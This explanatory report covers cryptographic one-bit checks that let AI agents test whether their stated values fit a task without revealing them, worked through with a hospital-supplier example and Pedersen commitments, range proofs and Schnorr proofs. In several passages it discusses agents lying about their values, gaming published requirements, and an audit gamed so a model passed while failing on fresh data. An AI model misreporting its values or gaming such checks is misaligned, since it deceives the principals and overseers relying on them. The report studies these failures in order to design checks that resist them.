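# One-bit compatibility checks: how AI agents can test each other's values without revealing them

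## What a one-bit check of values is for

A one-bit compatibility check lets two AI agents find out whether their stated values fit a joint task, while learning as little else about each other as possible. An AI agent is a program that acts for a person or an organisation (its principal), for example by negotiating a purchase. Its *value profile* is a structured list of its stated values, priorities and refusals, which may or may not match what the agent does. The check tests one or both profiles against a *requirement*, which is an exact condition for one *purpose* (the specific task or exchange that brings the two agents together). The only intended output is a yes or no on whether the requirement is met, which is one bit of information.

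No published system appears to run exactly this kind of check on agents' values. But cryptographers have worked for four decades on the general problem of testing hidden data, and a few recent systems let AI agents prove facts about other kinds of private data. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related problems, and it matters which problem each result concerns.

As a running example, suppose a hospital's purchasing agent is negotiating with a supplier's agent over a contract that would give the supplier access to patient records. Each agent rates the importance of patient privacy from 0 to 15. The hospital's rating is 14 and the supplier's is 13, and neither knows the other's number. The hospital might require the supplier's rating to be at least 12, or the two might agree that their ratings must differ by at most 2. The answer is yes in both cases, since 13 is above 12 and the ratings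 differ by 1. A real profile would have many entries, but a single number is enough to show most of the difficulties.

### Why agents would test each other, and why they would hide

The hospital's agent has good reason to ask, because a supplier that rates privacy at 3 might sign the same contract and then handle the records carelessly. Gopalakrishna (2026) writes in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* that agents today either send each other the raw data or accept a plain-language assurance that a value complies with policy. The supplier's agent loses almost nothing by giving a false assurance. Sending the whole profile tells the hospital's agent more, but the supplier cannot take it back if the deal falls through.

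*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of bind a verification dilemma, in which a party must either reveal much more than the fact in question or reveal nothing and lose the opportunity. Its cases come from law and business and none involve AI, but the reasons for holding back apply fairly well to AI agents too.

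The opening case concerns exploitation in bargaining. TargetSmart, an American campaign-data firm, alleged in a 2018 complaint that an investment firm approached it about funding partnerships or mergers and asked for more information than a valuation needed. TargetSmart handed over source code, client information and vendor agreements. According to the complaint, the investment firm represented TargetSmart's chief competitor and leaked the material to it in breach of a confidentiality agreement. The economist Kenneth Arrow had described the underlying problem decades earlier, observing that a buyer cannot judge a piece of information without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Confidentiality agreements offer limited protection because they provide damages only after a leak, and people cannot unlearn what they have read. An AI agent's memory can be wiped, but the other side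 then has to verify the wiping, which raises the same problem.

An opponent can use an agent's values more directly than its source code. *Zero-Knowledge Cooperation*, a post by bryjnar on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an agent that refuses to give in to threats unless the stakes get very high. The agent wants everyone to believe that it never gives in, because an opponent who learns the real threshold can make a threat that exceeds it. The hospital has a milder version of this problem. A supplier who saw a rating of 14 out of 15 could guess that the hospital will reject most competing suppliers, and could then raise its price.

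Disclosure can also spoil the test. Bamberger and colleagues recount that the US Federal Reserve ran yearly stress tests on banks but kept the details and scoring criteria secret. The New York Fed's chief of research said that publishing them would make the tests easier to circumvent. But the secrecy also caused the banks' figures to diverge from the Fed's, and government auditors warned that it could inhibit compliance. A supplier's agent that knows which values the hospital is looking for can game the test in the same way, by writing them into its profile just to pass.

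When the hospital's rating is 14, both requirements in the example accept supplier ratings of 12, 13, 14 and 15. But the supplier knows that the threshold is 12 only under the first requirement, because under the second the acceptable range depends on a rating the hospital keeps private. Hiding that rating therefore protects the test as well as the hospital. The protection is limited, since anyone can guess that a hospital cares a good deal about patient privacy.

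Finally, a profile may expose the people behind the agent. If an agent refuses certain work because its principal has religious or political objections to it, the list of refusals partly records the principal's beliefs. The nearest evidence in Bamberger and colleagues concerns personal facts. People who only need to prove they are old enough for a service end up handing over their identity, which someone may later steal or combine with other data. They quote the IBM cryptographer Maria Dubovitskaya: "If your personal data is never collected, it cannot be stolen." Applying this to beliefs is an extrapolation, though beliefs seem at least as sensitive as a birthday.

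An agent with bad values has as much reason to hide them as an agent with a weak bargaining position, and an observer can't tell the two apart. A check that reveals only whether the agents' values are compatible would remove the bargaining reason for secrecy, so refusing to run it would be some evidence of bad values. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the check really reveals nothing else.

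### The trusted third party

Suppose both agents completely trusted the same third party. The hospital's agent gives this person its 14, the supplier's agent gives its 13, and the third party applies the requirement, announces "yes" and forgets both numbers. Every protocol for a one-bit check is designed to imitate this arrangement without the third party. Cryptographers also use the arrangement to define security. A protocol is secure if a dishonest participant can achieve through it only what they could also have achieved with the trusted third party.

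In the ideal that Bamberger and colleagues describe, an "imaginary trusted party" computes the result and then disappears. Besides secrecy, they require that an honest participant get the correct result even if others misbehave. Each side's input must also be independent of the other's hidden input. Otherwise, a supplier might copy the hospital's sealed rating, submit it as its own, and pass the comparison without ever knowing the number.

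The problem dates from 1982, when Yao asked in *Protocols for Secure Computations* how two millionaires could find out which was richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. In general, one party holds a number *i*, the other holds *j*, and they want to compute a function *f*(*i*, *j*) so that each learns only what the result implies. The result may still reveal a fair amount. A hospital that receives a yes to "at least 12" knows that the supplier's rating is 12, 13, 14 or 15, and even a perfect third party could not have prevented that. Yao also sketched a use close to this one, which he called oblivious negotiation. The buyer and seller of a house each have a bargaining strategy, the two strategies determine the outcome, and each side learns only that the other's strategy is consistent with the outcome.

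The principals could use an actual third party instead. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes "alignment certificates", which independent auditors would issue and some markets would require for entry. An auditor could serve as the third party if both principals trusted it. But it would presumably have to read the profiles, so their secrecy would depend on its honesty and computer security. A general certificate also would not answer the hospital's question unless the auditor had happened to test for it.

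Mathematics or hardware can take the place of a trusted person, and the choice of method depends on whose secrets the answer involves. In a *one-sided check*, one agent proves that its hidden profile meets a requirement known to the other agent, such as "at least 12". The usual tools are a commitment, a sealed record of the rating that its owner cannot change later, and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other agent that the sealed rating passes and reveals nothing else. A *two-sided check* depends on both hidden profiles, as with "differ by at most 2". An ordinary zero-knowledge proof does not work here because, as Bamberger and colleagues explain, no single party knows all the facts it would have to cover. The agents instead need secure two-party computation, a protocol in which they jointly compute the answer from their private numbers and learn only that answer. Either kind of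 check could also run inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that keeps its data from the machine's operator.

How good the imitation needs to be depends on the opponent. A *curious* party follows the protocol but keeps every message and infers whatever it can. A *cheating* party breaks the rules, perhaps by sending malformed messages or misreporting the result. In Yao's basic solution to the millionaires' problem, one of the two works out the answer first and then tells the other, so he could lie. The pair could catch him by opening all their private calculations afterwards, but that would expose the numbers they wanted to hide. Yao stated a theorem that, for any function a circuit can compute, there is a protocol that keeps the probability of undetected cheating below any chosen limit. The protocol requires more communication, but neither side has to reveal its number.

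Bamberger and colleagues say that protecting only against curious parties can be enough where contracts and courts keep everyone to the rules, but they consider it insufficient for the legal disputes they study. A one-time meeting between agents acting for strangers looks more like those disputes, so it is safer to assume that the other agent may cheat.

Even an ideal third party cannot stop the supplier's agent from lying about its own values, for example by reporting "13" when its honest answer would be 5. Yao noted that no protocol can stop a participant from behaving as if it held a different number; the most a protocol can do is make this the only way to cheat. Bamberger and colleagues similarly explain that mathematics can guarantee that a sealed record pins down one particular set of data, but assurance that it is the right set has to come from elsewhere, such as an audit, existing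 records or the threat of punishment for perjury. In Gopalakrishna's terms, a proof binds a statement to a committed value and never to the system of record. For a bank balance, there is at least a ledger to check, but the closest thing to a record of an agent's values is its conduct, much of which lies in the future.

### Two forum proposals

The idea of applying such tools to the inner workings of AI agents goes back at least to two posts on LessWrong. *Zero-Knowledge Cooperation* starts from a difficulty in decision theory. Some theoretical agents can cooperate if they can read each other's source code, but source code gives away everything that an opponent might exploit. What agent A really wants to convey to agent B is the bare fact that A is likely to cooperate. The post contains a protocol for this, based on fully homomorphic encryption, a form of encryption that lets someone compute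 on data without decrypting it:

1. A encrypts its source code with its own key and sends it to B.
2. B runs a program, the Validator, on the encrypted code. The Validator outputs 1 if the code looks trustworthy and 0 if not, and adds B's digital signature. The result is still under A's encryption, so B cannot read it yet.
3. A decrypts the result, makes sure that it holds only a 0 or a 1 with a signature, and sends it back. B recognises its own signature, which A could not have forged, and so knows that the answer came from B's program.

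The protocol's weakness is that A never sees which program B ran, so B can extract any single bit about A, including whether A would give in to blackmail. The author acknowledges this, and says in the comments that they found no way for both sides to be sure the right program had run. One commenter worried that B could also compare encrypted outputs and keep asking questions indefinitely. The author replied that fresh randomness in the encryption should prevent this, but B can still extract one arbitrary bit per run.

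The general procedure in Bamberger and colleagues includes the missing step. The two sides first agree on a sealed record of the data, then on the exact program that will test it, and only then run the proof. For values, this means the requirement must be fixed and known to both agents before anyone computes anything.

The post treats whether the code A submits is the code A runs as a separate problem, and it calls the encryption prohibitively resource-intensive. It also makes the strong assumption that the Validator can read source code and recognise trustworthiness. Testing a value profile instead makes the Validator trivial, since comparing 13 with 12 takes one line of code, but the check then covers only what the agent states about itself. The post also suggests that agents could publish the results of past games under anonymous tokens, and that an agent could prove to a chosen partner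 that a token was its own. This would provide evidence of conduct, although nothing in the sketch would stop an agent from showing only the games in which it had behaved well.

The other post came from a concern about governance. Its author argues that defining a boundary between safe and unsafe AI and monitoring everyone for violations would, as hardware improves, end with the surveillance of every personal computer. The author proposes that agents instead use zero-knowledge proofs to signal to a public blockchain that they are staying within safe limits, and describes three versions. An agent could send a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its source code for comparison with an approved list. It could prove that it had correctly calculated and paid a "tax" on actions that reduce the range of possible futures. Or it could prove that its utility function, the formal statement of what it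 is trying to achieve, belonged to an acceptable set, such as those that obey a rule against harming humans.

The utility-function version is the closest precursor to the one-sided check, since its requirement is public and the agent's values are hidden. It is also the least worked out, because the post has no protocol for it, no method for turning "do not harm humans" into a condition a program can test, and no way to confirm that the agent acts on the utility function used in the proof. The hash version is easier to build but hides little, because anyone with the approved list can see which program on it the agent claims to run.

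### What the evidence has to answer

Any working version of the check raises four questions. The first is whether the answer is correct even when one side cheats. Mathematical proofs address this, but they depend on their assumptions. The second is what the check leaks, both through the answer and through the way the computation runs. Finding out requires calculation and attacks on real systems. The third is how much time, computing and communication the check needs. This has been measured, but nearly always on data other than values. The fourth is whether an agent that states a 13 behaves differently from one that states a 5. Only experiments on behaviour can settle this. If there is no difference, the hospital will have proof about a number that has no bearing on its patients.

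## How a purpose becomes a yes-or-no requirement

A program can only test entries with fixed meanings, such as numbers, labels and explicit rules. It can test "privacy: 13" if both agents know what the scale measures, but it can't test "cares about patients". *Towards Value-Constrained Credit Assignment in Fully Delegated AI Cooperatives* (2026) gives two ways of stating values when a principal hands work to an agent: writing explicit rules, or having a system learn preferences from comparisons between options. *VACS* (2026), a method for keeping groups of AI agents within stated values, learns from comparisons and represents a profile as a list of weights that add up to 1.

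Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)* is open-source software that compares agents' declared values without hiding them. Its profiles, called "alignment cards", combine labels, rules and numbers. The sample card, for a shopping agent, declares values such as transparency, names practices that conflict with them, such as hidden fees, and forbids actions like sharing credentials. It also requires the principal's approval for any purchase above 100.

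### Forms a requirement can take

Suppose the hospital's agent rates privacy at 14 and speed at 6, and the supplier's agent rates them at 13 and 3. Each profile also lists refusals and declared values. A requirement could then take any of these forms:

- A threshold compares one rating with a fixed number. "Privacy at least 12" accepts the supplier's 13.
- A required set lists items that the profile must contain, such as refusals to sell patient records and to re-identify patients. A supplier with only one of the two refusals fails.
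- A forbidden pair is a combination that the two profiles must not contain between them. If the hospital lists data resale as a conflict and the supplier declares it as a value, the answer is no, however well everything else matches.
- A weighted distance adds up the differences between the profiles and counts the important ones more. If privacy counts triple, the distance is 3 × |14 − 13| + |6 − 3| = 6, which passes under a limit of 8.
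- AND and OR join simpler conditions, as in "privacy at least 12 AND (refuses resale OR accepts a yearly audit)".

Gopalakrishna's design covers thresholds, ranges, set membership and Boolean combinations of these, all applied to one agent's hidden data. Forbidden pairs and distances involve both agents' profiles, so they need a two-sided check unless one agent publishes its profile.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for sorting agents into groups that can agree on shared values. Each agent states how far it is willing to move from its own position. One way to start the method is to link two agents only if the distance between them is below both of their tolerances. In the paper's example, friends planning a trip give weights to power, tradition and safety. One friend's weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and another's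 are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, it is 0.4. The two would pass on weights if both tolerated 0.5, and fail if either tolerated only 0.3.

But similarity is often the wrong thing to require. Suppliers that rate privacy at 13 and 15 are equally far from the hospital's 14, even though the hospital would presumably welcome the 15. The limit of 8 and the threshold of 12 are also fairly arbitrary. A better-founded requirement would start from the decisions the hospital wants the supplier to make.

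### Deriving the requirement from decisions

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) works out how to turn a purpose into a yes-or-no requirement when a human tests a robot. The aim was a short, fixed set of questions that a human could give any robot, like a driving test. A footnote suggests that the results could also help two robots find out whether they can work together, which is the case this report covers.

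They define values through a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every state of the world that the robot might bring about. Let *B*(*s*) be the most reward that anyone could collect starting from state *s*, and let *A*(*s*) be what the robot's behaviour would collect from there, both counted by the human's reward function. The robot is aligned within a margin ε if

*B*(*s*) − *A*(*s*) ≤ ε for every state *s*,

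and it is exactly aligned if ε is zero. The robot's values can therefore differ from the human's, so long as acting on them costs the human nothing. The definition also runs in one direction only. A hospital with no preference about delivery times is compatible with any supplier's schedule, but a supplier with firm views on schedules may not be compatible with a hospital that chooses times at random.

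The test becomes simple under a further assumption, that rewards are weighted sums of features which both sides share. Take two features, privacy and speed, and suppose the supplier has to repair a scanner remotely. It can strip patients' names from the records first (the careful option) or skip that step (the quick option). The careful option scores 3 on privacy and 1 on speed, and the quick option scores 1 and 5. An agent that gives privacy the weight *p* and speed the weight *s* values the careful option at 3*p* + *s* and the quick one at *p* + 5*s*. It prefers the careful option exactly when

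2*p* − 4*s* > 0.

The hospital's weights of 14 and 6 give 28 − 24 = 4. This is positive, so the hospital wants the careful option, and it requires a supplier's ratings to give a positive result too. The supplier's ratings of 13 and 3 pass with 26 − 12 = 14, while a rival's ratings of 13 and 8 fail with 26 − 32 = −6. A threshold on privacy alone would have accepted both. Only the ratio between the ratings matters, so a supplier can't pass by doubling them all.

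Most tasks involve a series of decisions, and each action affects what happens later. Brown and colleagues therefore replace each option's scores with the expected future total of each feature, counting later amounts for less. Once the environment and the human's best course of action are set, these totals are fixed numbers, so every comparison is still a linear inequality in the robot's weights. In each state, the tester pairs every action that is best for the human with every action that isn't, and writes down one inequality per pair. A rational robot whose weights satisfy all these inequalities is exactly aligned.

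Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half, and the paper calls the remaining region of acceptable weights the aligned reward polytope. Many of the inequalities are redundant. In one small test world, where a robot must cross an island to a goal without entering the water, two comparisons are enough to determine whether the robot is aligned. It must prefer reaching the goal to wandering, and walking on land to entering the water.

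The inequalities have to be strict because an agent with all its weights at zero would satisfy "at least as good" everywhere and could still do anything. However, the strict condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some agents that would act as required still fail it. Suppose the hospital is equally happy with couriers A and B and dislikes C, while the supplier ranks them A, C, B. The supplier will always choose A, which suits the hospital, but it fails the inequality that compares B with C.

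The main theorem in the paper concerns what a tester needs to ask. If the robot is rational and shares the human's *k* features, any one of four kinds of query suffices:

1. The tester asks for the weights themselves, which takes one query.
2. The tester asks for the reward in particular states and solves for the weights, which takes at most *k* queries.
3. The tester asks how much future reward the robot expects from particular states and actions. This takes at most *k*(*d* + 1) queries, where *d* is the largest number of states that can follow a single action.
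4. The tester asks which of two courses of action the robot prefers. Each answer gives one inequality, and random comparisons narrow the region so fast that a logarithmic number of them gives a close approximation.

Watching what the robot does is not on the list. With no assumptions about how a robot chooses, no finite number of observed actions can prove exact alignment, because a robot that acts at random might happen to choose well every time. (The paper's approximate tests based on behaviour belong with the later evidence on conduct.)

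All four methods depend on truthful answers, and none hides anything. The first gives the tester the robot's entire list of weights. But the final step only multiplies those weights by known constants, adds up the results and checks their signs. A cryptographic check could do that arithmetic on hidden weights and reveal only whether every inequality holds. The hospital would either publish the inequalities or supply them as its own secret input. Publishing 2*p* − 4*s* > 0 shows that the hospital prefers the careful option for this repair, but it doesn't reveal the 14 or the 6.

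### Why a pass holds for one purpose

The constants in the inequality come from the task, so a different task gives a different requirement. Suppose the scanner breaks down during an emergency. The careful option still scores 3 on privacy and 1 on speed, but the quick option now scores 2 and 5, because the engineers need only one patient's record. The careful option is better if *p* − 4*s* > 0. For the hospital, *p* − 4*s* = 14 − 24 = −10, so it wants the quick option. A compatible supplier must therefore also have *p* − 4*s* < 0.

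| Purpose | Requirement | Hospital (14, 6) | Supplier (13, 3) | Rival (13, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine repair | 2*p* − 4*s* > 0 | 4 | 14, passes | −6, fails |
| Emergency repair | *p* − 4*s* < 0 | −10 | 1, fails | −19, passes |

The agents' values are the same in every row. The supplier would protect privacy when the hospital needs speed, and the rival would do the opposite, so neither is more aligned overall. Brown and colleagues define alignment for a particular environment. Mnemom's comparison function likewise takes a description of the task along with the two cards.

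A second theorem in *Value Alignment Verification* shows that a single test could cover every task in an idealised setting, where the tester can build any environment and see the robot's complete plan for it. The test needs only two environments. In every state of each, the robot chooses between staying put and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, as judged by the tester. The tester sets the odds of reaching the best state so that an agent with the tester's values would just prefer to stay put in the first environment and just prefer to gamble in the second. A rational robot that always makes these same choices must value every state almost exactly as the tester does, once both reward functions are put on the same scale.

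That is a demanding standard, and both suppliers in the table would probably fail it, even though each is right for one of the jobs. An agent that needs a partner for only one contract has little reason to insist on it. But a yes for routine repairs should not count as proof that the supplier's values are good in general.

### Words, contexts and judgement

So far the numbers have meant the same thing to both agents, but they might not. In an example from Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, four friends rate how safe a private car is on a scale from 1 to 7, and their scores are 7, 3, 3 and 1. One of the friends who answered 3 considers himself a bad driver. Two friends could give safety the same weight and still choose different ways to travel, because they disagree about what is safe.

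*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) treats a value as a label that gets its meaning from a *grounding*, an ordering of options by how well they accord with the value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that agents need a common grounding before anyone can compare their value systems. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and colleagues, 2023) had already shown formally that a system that infers someone's values from behaviour can go systematically wrong if it ignores differences in concepts.

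Brown and colleagues also call shared features their biggest assumption. They reply that newer techniques let a robot detect when its features can't explain what a human does, and ask about the missing ones. Fixing the meanings beforehand seems more practical for two agents that want to keep their values private. *VACS* does this by defining each value as something measurable, such as the share of steps that satisfy a safety constraint. The agents could also include their interpretations in their profiles. The linking condition in Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues compares the agents' weights and their scores for each option, so it would detect the disagreement about cars. With two options and three values, this adds six numbers per agent, and a realistic contract would need many more.

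Shared definitions still don't guarantee compatibility if the agents have different information. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent that promises to leave the buyer a fixed share of a product's value and a buyer's agent that demands a fixed share. Suppose both shares are 20%. If the seller's agent estimates the value at 100, it will charge 80. If the buyer's agent estimates 90, it will pay at most 72, and there is no sale. A check that the two percentages match would have returned yes. A proof that the seller followed its rule wouldn't help, because the dispute is about the estimate. This is a theoretical result about prices, but a supplier and a hospital could disagree in the same way about how risky a data transfer is.

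An agent's rating of a value can also depend on context. It may rate privacy at 13 for billing records and much lower when a patient is unconscious and a doctor needs the file. A single rating can't express this, but a conditional rule can. *VACS* writes each value requirement as a rule with one condition that holds before an action and another that must hold after it. The hospital's rule might be that if a file contains patient names and there is no emergency, then after any transfer the recipient must be on the approved list. A program can easily check whether a profile contains that rule. But somebody has to think of the exceptions in advance, and the rule gives the wrong answer for any they miss.

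The hardest conditions are those that need judgement, such as "handles patient records responsibly". Language models asked to decide whether such conditions are met disagree even when they read the same text. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, and asked whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, against 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when judges always agree, was 0.42. In one case, a judge objected that a model's explanation of how banks assess loans lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while another accepted it because it was clearly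 educational.

The scenarios in that study deliberately set values against each other, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher. Still, two other studies also found that model judges disagree. *BMMS* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 40 prompts for violations of hard constraints in its own specification. Depending on which model judged, GPT-4o violated them on 14, 9 or 17 prompts (35.0%, 22.5% or 42.5%). It would meet a requirement of "at most 30% violations" with only one of the three judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports especially low agreement on interpretive criteria such as cultural sensitivity, and warns that adding judges can increase the variability. All three studies had models judge responses, and a value profile may be easier or harder to judge.

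Two agents could still use a model as the judge if the requirement named the exact model, version and instructions. The answer would then be reproducible if the model ran deterministically, but it would depend on the choice of model. Alternatively, an auditor could issue a rating beforehand, and the check would only compare it with a threshold. That keeps the check simple, but the agents have to trust the auditor.

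### Who writes the requirement

The hospital learns nothing from a correct proof if every supplier meets the requirement, as with "privacy at least 0". Gopalakrishna doesn't let agents write their own conditions, because a compromised agent could register a spending cap of about two billion and then comply with it. A governance team keeps a registry of conditions and signs each entry, which has an identifier, a version number, parameters and an owner. The gateway that verifies proofs checks the signature when an entry is published and each time it reads one, so it can detect later tampering.

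This works inside one company, where the agents have a common authority. A hospital and an outside supplier usually don't. The requirement will tend to be loose if the supplier writes it. If the hospital does, it can make the requirement narrow enough to serve as a probe, because a yes to "privacy is exactly 13" reveals the exact rating. The hospital could also add conditions unrelated to the contract, such as one about refusals that reflect the religious beliefs of the supplier's owner.

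A requirement that combines conditions can be looser than it looks. Almost any supplier can pass "Privacy at least 12 OR replies within a week" by replying within a week, however weak its privacy. A requirement that joins conditions with AND can be impossible to pass, because no profile can meet them all. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of conflict in OpenAI's specification, where the instruction to assume good intentions sometimes clashed with safety restrictions, so neither helping nor refusing fully complied. An agent that wanted to block a deal could write contradictory conditions on purpose and blame the failed check on the other side's values.

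Both agents therefore need the right to refuse a requirement. Before accepting one, they could test it on a few invented profiles, including some that should obviously pass and some that should obviously fail. A trade body or regulator could also publish standard requirements for common purposes, so strangers wouldn't have to negotiate the wording each time. But published requirements would be easier to game, as published stress-test criteria are.

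## Proof that one agent's committed values meet a requirement

Suppose the hospital's agent and the supplier's agent have settled on the requirement "privacy at least 12", and the supplier's agent now has to prove that its hidden 13 passes. A one-sided check takes five steps:

1. The agents fix the exact requirement and give it a name and a version number.
2. The supplier's agent sends a commitment to its rating.
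3. The hospital's agent sends a random number that it has never used before, known as a *nonce*.
4. The supplier's agent sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rating is at least 12. The proof is valid only for this requirement, this pair of agents and this nonce.
5. The hospital's agent runs a verification program, which accepts or rejects the proof.

Gopalakrishna built the closest working system, which applies these steps to order amounts instead of values. In its main example, a trading agent proves that a client's $7.35 million order is within a $10 million limit without revealing the order's amount.

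The commitment can also come before the requirement, as in the procedure that Bamberger and colleagues describe, which makes the proof harder to game. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied audits in which a company proves that a hidden AI model meets some standard. If the company saw the test data before committing to a model, it could choose its training data so that the model scored over 99% on the audit and under 30% on fresh data from the same source, even though the cryptography worked correctly. A threshold on a stated rating is even easier to game. If suppliers had to commit to every entry in their profiles in advance and use the same commitments for each new customer, they couldn't adjust the profile to each requirement.

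### Sealing the rating

The supplier's agent can't seal a rating by sending only its hash. There are only 16 possible ratings, so the hospital's agent can hash every number from 0 to 15 and see which result matches. This works with any hash function, even one that is hard to run backwards. The supplier's agent therefore has to hash the rating together with a long random string, which the hospital's agent would also have to guess.

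A commitment is therefore computed from the rating and some secret randomness. The supplier *opens* a commitment by revealing both, so that anyone can recompute it. A good commitment is *hiding*, meaning it gives the hospital no information about the rating, and *binding*, meaning the supplier can't open it as two different ratings. In a one-bit check, the supplier never opens the commitment and only proves facts about an opening that it knows.

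A hash with added randomness would do for sealing, but it is awkward to prove things about. Gopalakrishna uses a scheme from Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, which lets people do arithmetic on sealed numbers. A small version works with remainders after division by 47. For example, 6 × 9 = 54, which leaves 7. The agents use two public numbers, *g* = 2 and *h* = 3. The powers of each run through the same 23 remainders and then repeat, so exponents count modulo 23. To commit to a rating *s*, the supplier's agent picks a random *t* between 0 and 22 and computes

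*C* = *g*^*s* · *h*^*t*.

Suppose the agent picks *t* = 5 for its rating of 13. Dividing 2^13 by 47 leaves a remainder of 14, and dividing 3^5 by 47 leaves 8. The product of these remainders, 14 × 8 = 112, leaves 18 when divided by 47, so the agent sends 18.

The hospital's agent can't work back from 18 to 13, because 18 is also 2^9 · 3^4 and 2^15 · 3^17. For every possible rating, exactly one *t* gives 18. The supplier chose *t* at random, so 18 is equally likely whatever the rating is, and even unlimited computing power would not help.

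The same fact threatens the binding property. A supplier that found the second opening could seal a 13 and later claim to have sealed a 9. Pedersen proved that finding two openings is as hard as finding the *discrete logarithm* of *h*, the exponent that turns *g* into *h*. The openings (13, 5) and (9, 4) give (13 − 9) / (4 − 5) = −4, which is 19 modulo 23, and 2^19 leaves a remainder of 3, which is *h*. Anyone can find this exponent by trying 23 possibilities, so the example is far too small to be secure. Real systems use groups with more than 2^250 elements, where no known method is feasible on an ordinary computer.

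The supplier also shouldn't choose the public numbers *g* and *h* alone. If it made *h* by raising *g* to a secret power, it would know the discrete logarithm and could open any of its commitments to any value. In Pedersen's scheme, either a trusted centre chooses the numbers or the participants choose them jointly through a coin-flipping protocol.

In *Commitment Schemes from OWFs with Applications to Quantum Oblivious Transfer*, Lorünser, Ramacher and Valbusa (2025) give the standard result that no commitment scheme can make both properties unconditional. One side's protection therefore has to rest on the other side's limited computing power. If a commitment hides the rating perfectly, it must also have openings for other ratings, and a supplier with unlimited computing power could find one. If it has an opening for only one rating, a hospital with unlimited computing power could find that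 opening by trying every rating and every *t*.

Pedersen's scheme protects the supplier's secret unconditionally. Lorünser and colleagues describe a scheme by Naor that instead gives the hospital unconditional protection against the supplier changing its committed bit. The hospital sends a random string of 3*n* bits. The supplier stretches a secret random seed of *n* bits into 3*n* bits, then sends the result unchanged to commit to a 0, or combined bit by bit with the hospital's string to commit to a 1. The supplier can change its bit later only if the hospital's string equals the combination of two stretched seeds. There are at most 2^(2*n*) such combinations among 2^(3*n*) strings, so the chance is at most 1 in 2^*n*, however powerful the supplier's computer is. But the secrecy of the bit depends on nobody being able to tell stretched seeds from random strings.

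Pedersen's choice seems better for values, because the binding only has to last until the hospital has made its decision, whereas the supplier may want its profile to stay secret for decades. Someone with a quantum computer that can calculate discrete logarithms could open the old commitment 18 to any value, but still couldn't learn that it held 13.

### Subtracting the threshold

The hospital's agent has the commitment, 18, and the threshold, 12. It can divide the commitment by *g*^12 on its own, which subtracts 12 from the committed rating and leaves the randomness unchanged. Since 2^12 is 7 modulo 47, the agent needs the number that gives 18 when multiplied by 7. That number is 16, because 7 × 16 = 112, which is 18 modulo 47. So *D* = 16 is a commitment to 13 − 12 = 1, and the agent computed it without seeing the 13 or the 1.

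The supplier passes if the number sealed in *D* is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Any of these can be written with two binary digits, as *b*₀ + 2*b*₁. The supplier's number is 1, so *b*₀ = 1 and *b*₁ = 0. Its agent commits to each digit separately, choosing the randomness so that the pieces add up to the original 5:

- For *b*₀ = 1 with randomness 1, it sends 2^1 · 3^1 = 6.
- For *b*₁ = 0 with randomness 2, it sends 2^0 · 3^2 = 9.

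The hospital's agent checks that 6 · 9² = 486, which leaves a remainder of 16. This confirms that the two commitments combine into *D*. If the agent can also confirm that each commitment holds a 0 or a 1, it knows that the difference is between 0 and 3 and the rating is between 12 and 15. Cryptographers call this kind of proof a *range proof*.

A threshold of 12 is convenient because the gap up to 15 is 3, the largest number two binary digits can hold. With a threshold of 11, the difference could be as high as 4, which takes three digits, and three digits also allow 5, 6 and 7. A supplier could then pass with a "rating" of 18. A second range proof, showing that 15 minus the rating isn't negative, prevents this. Gopalakrishna's system always proves two ranges for this reason, one for the order amount and one for the limit minus the amount. It can also use Bulletproofs, more compact range proofs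 that don't require sending a separate commitment for every digit.

### Proving that a sealed digit is 0 or 1

Take the commitment 9, which holds a 0. A commitment to 0 is simply a power of *h*, so the supplier's agent has to show that it knows an exponent *r* for which 3^*r* leaves 9, without revealing that *r* = 2. Schnorr's protocol does this in three messages:

1. The supplier's agent picks a random number, say 4, and sends 3^4, which leaves 34.
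2. The hospital's agent sends a random challenge, say 5.
3. The supplier's agent sends 4 + 5 × 2 = 14.

The hospital's agent checks that 3^14 and 34 · 9^5 leave the same remainder when divided by 47. Both leave 14, so it accepts. The random 4 masks the secret 2 in the last message, so the hospital never sees the secret.

A supplier that didn't know *r* could have prepared for one particular challenge, but not for two. Suppose it could answer both 5 and 7 after sending the same 34. The correct answers are 14 and 18, so it could calculate (18 − 14) / (7 − 5) = 2, which is *r*. Anyone who can answer two challenges therefore in effect already knows *r*. A cheater succeeds only if it gets the one challenge it prepared for, which happens 1 time in 23 here and less than 1 time in 2^250 in a group of realistic size.

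The hospital must not learn *which* digit a commitment holds, because the two digits together would reveal the rating. It needs a proof that the commitment holds either a 0 or a 1. Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers, in *Proofs of Partial Knowledge and Simplified Design of Witness Hiding Protocols*, showed how to build such a proof from two Schnorr proofs, one real and one fake.

The supplier can easily fake a proof if it can choose the messages in any order. It picks the challenge and the response first, then works backwards to a first message that fits. This fails in a live exchange because the hospital picks the challenge after seeing the first message. Cramer and colleagues partly relax this rule by having the hospital send one total, which the supplier may divide between two challenges however it likes. The supplier can choose one challenge in advance and fake that proof, but the total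 then determines the other challenge, so the other proof must be honest.

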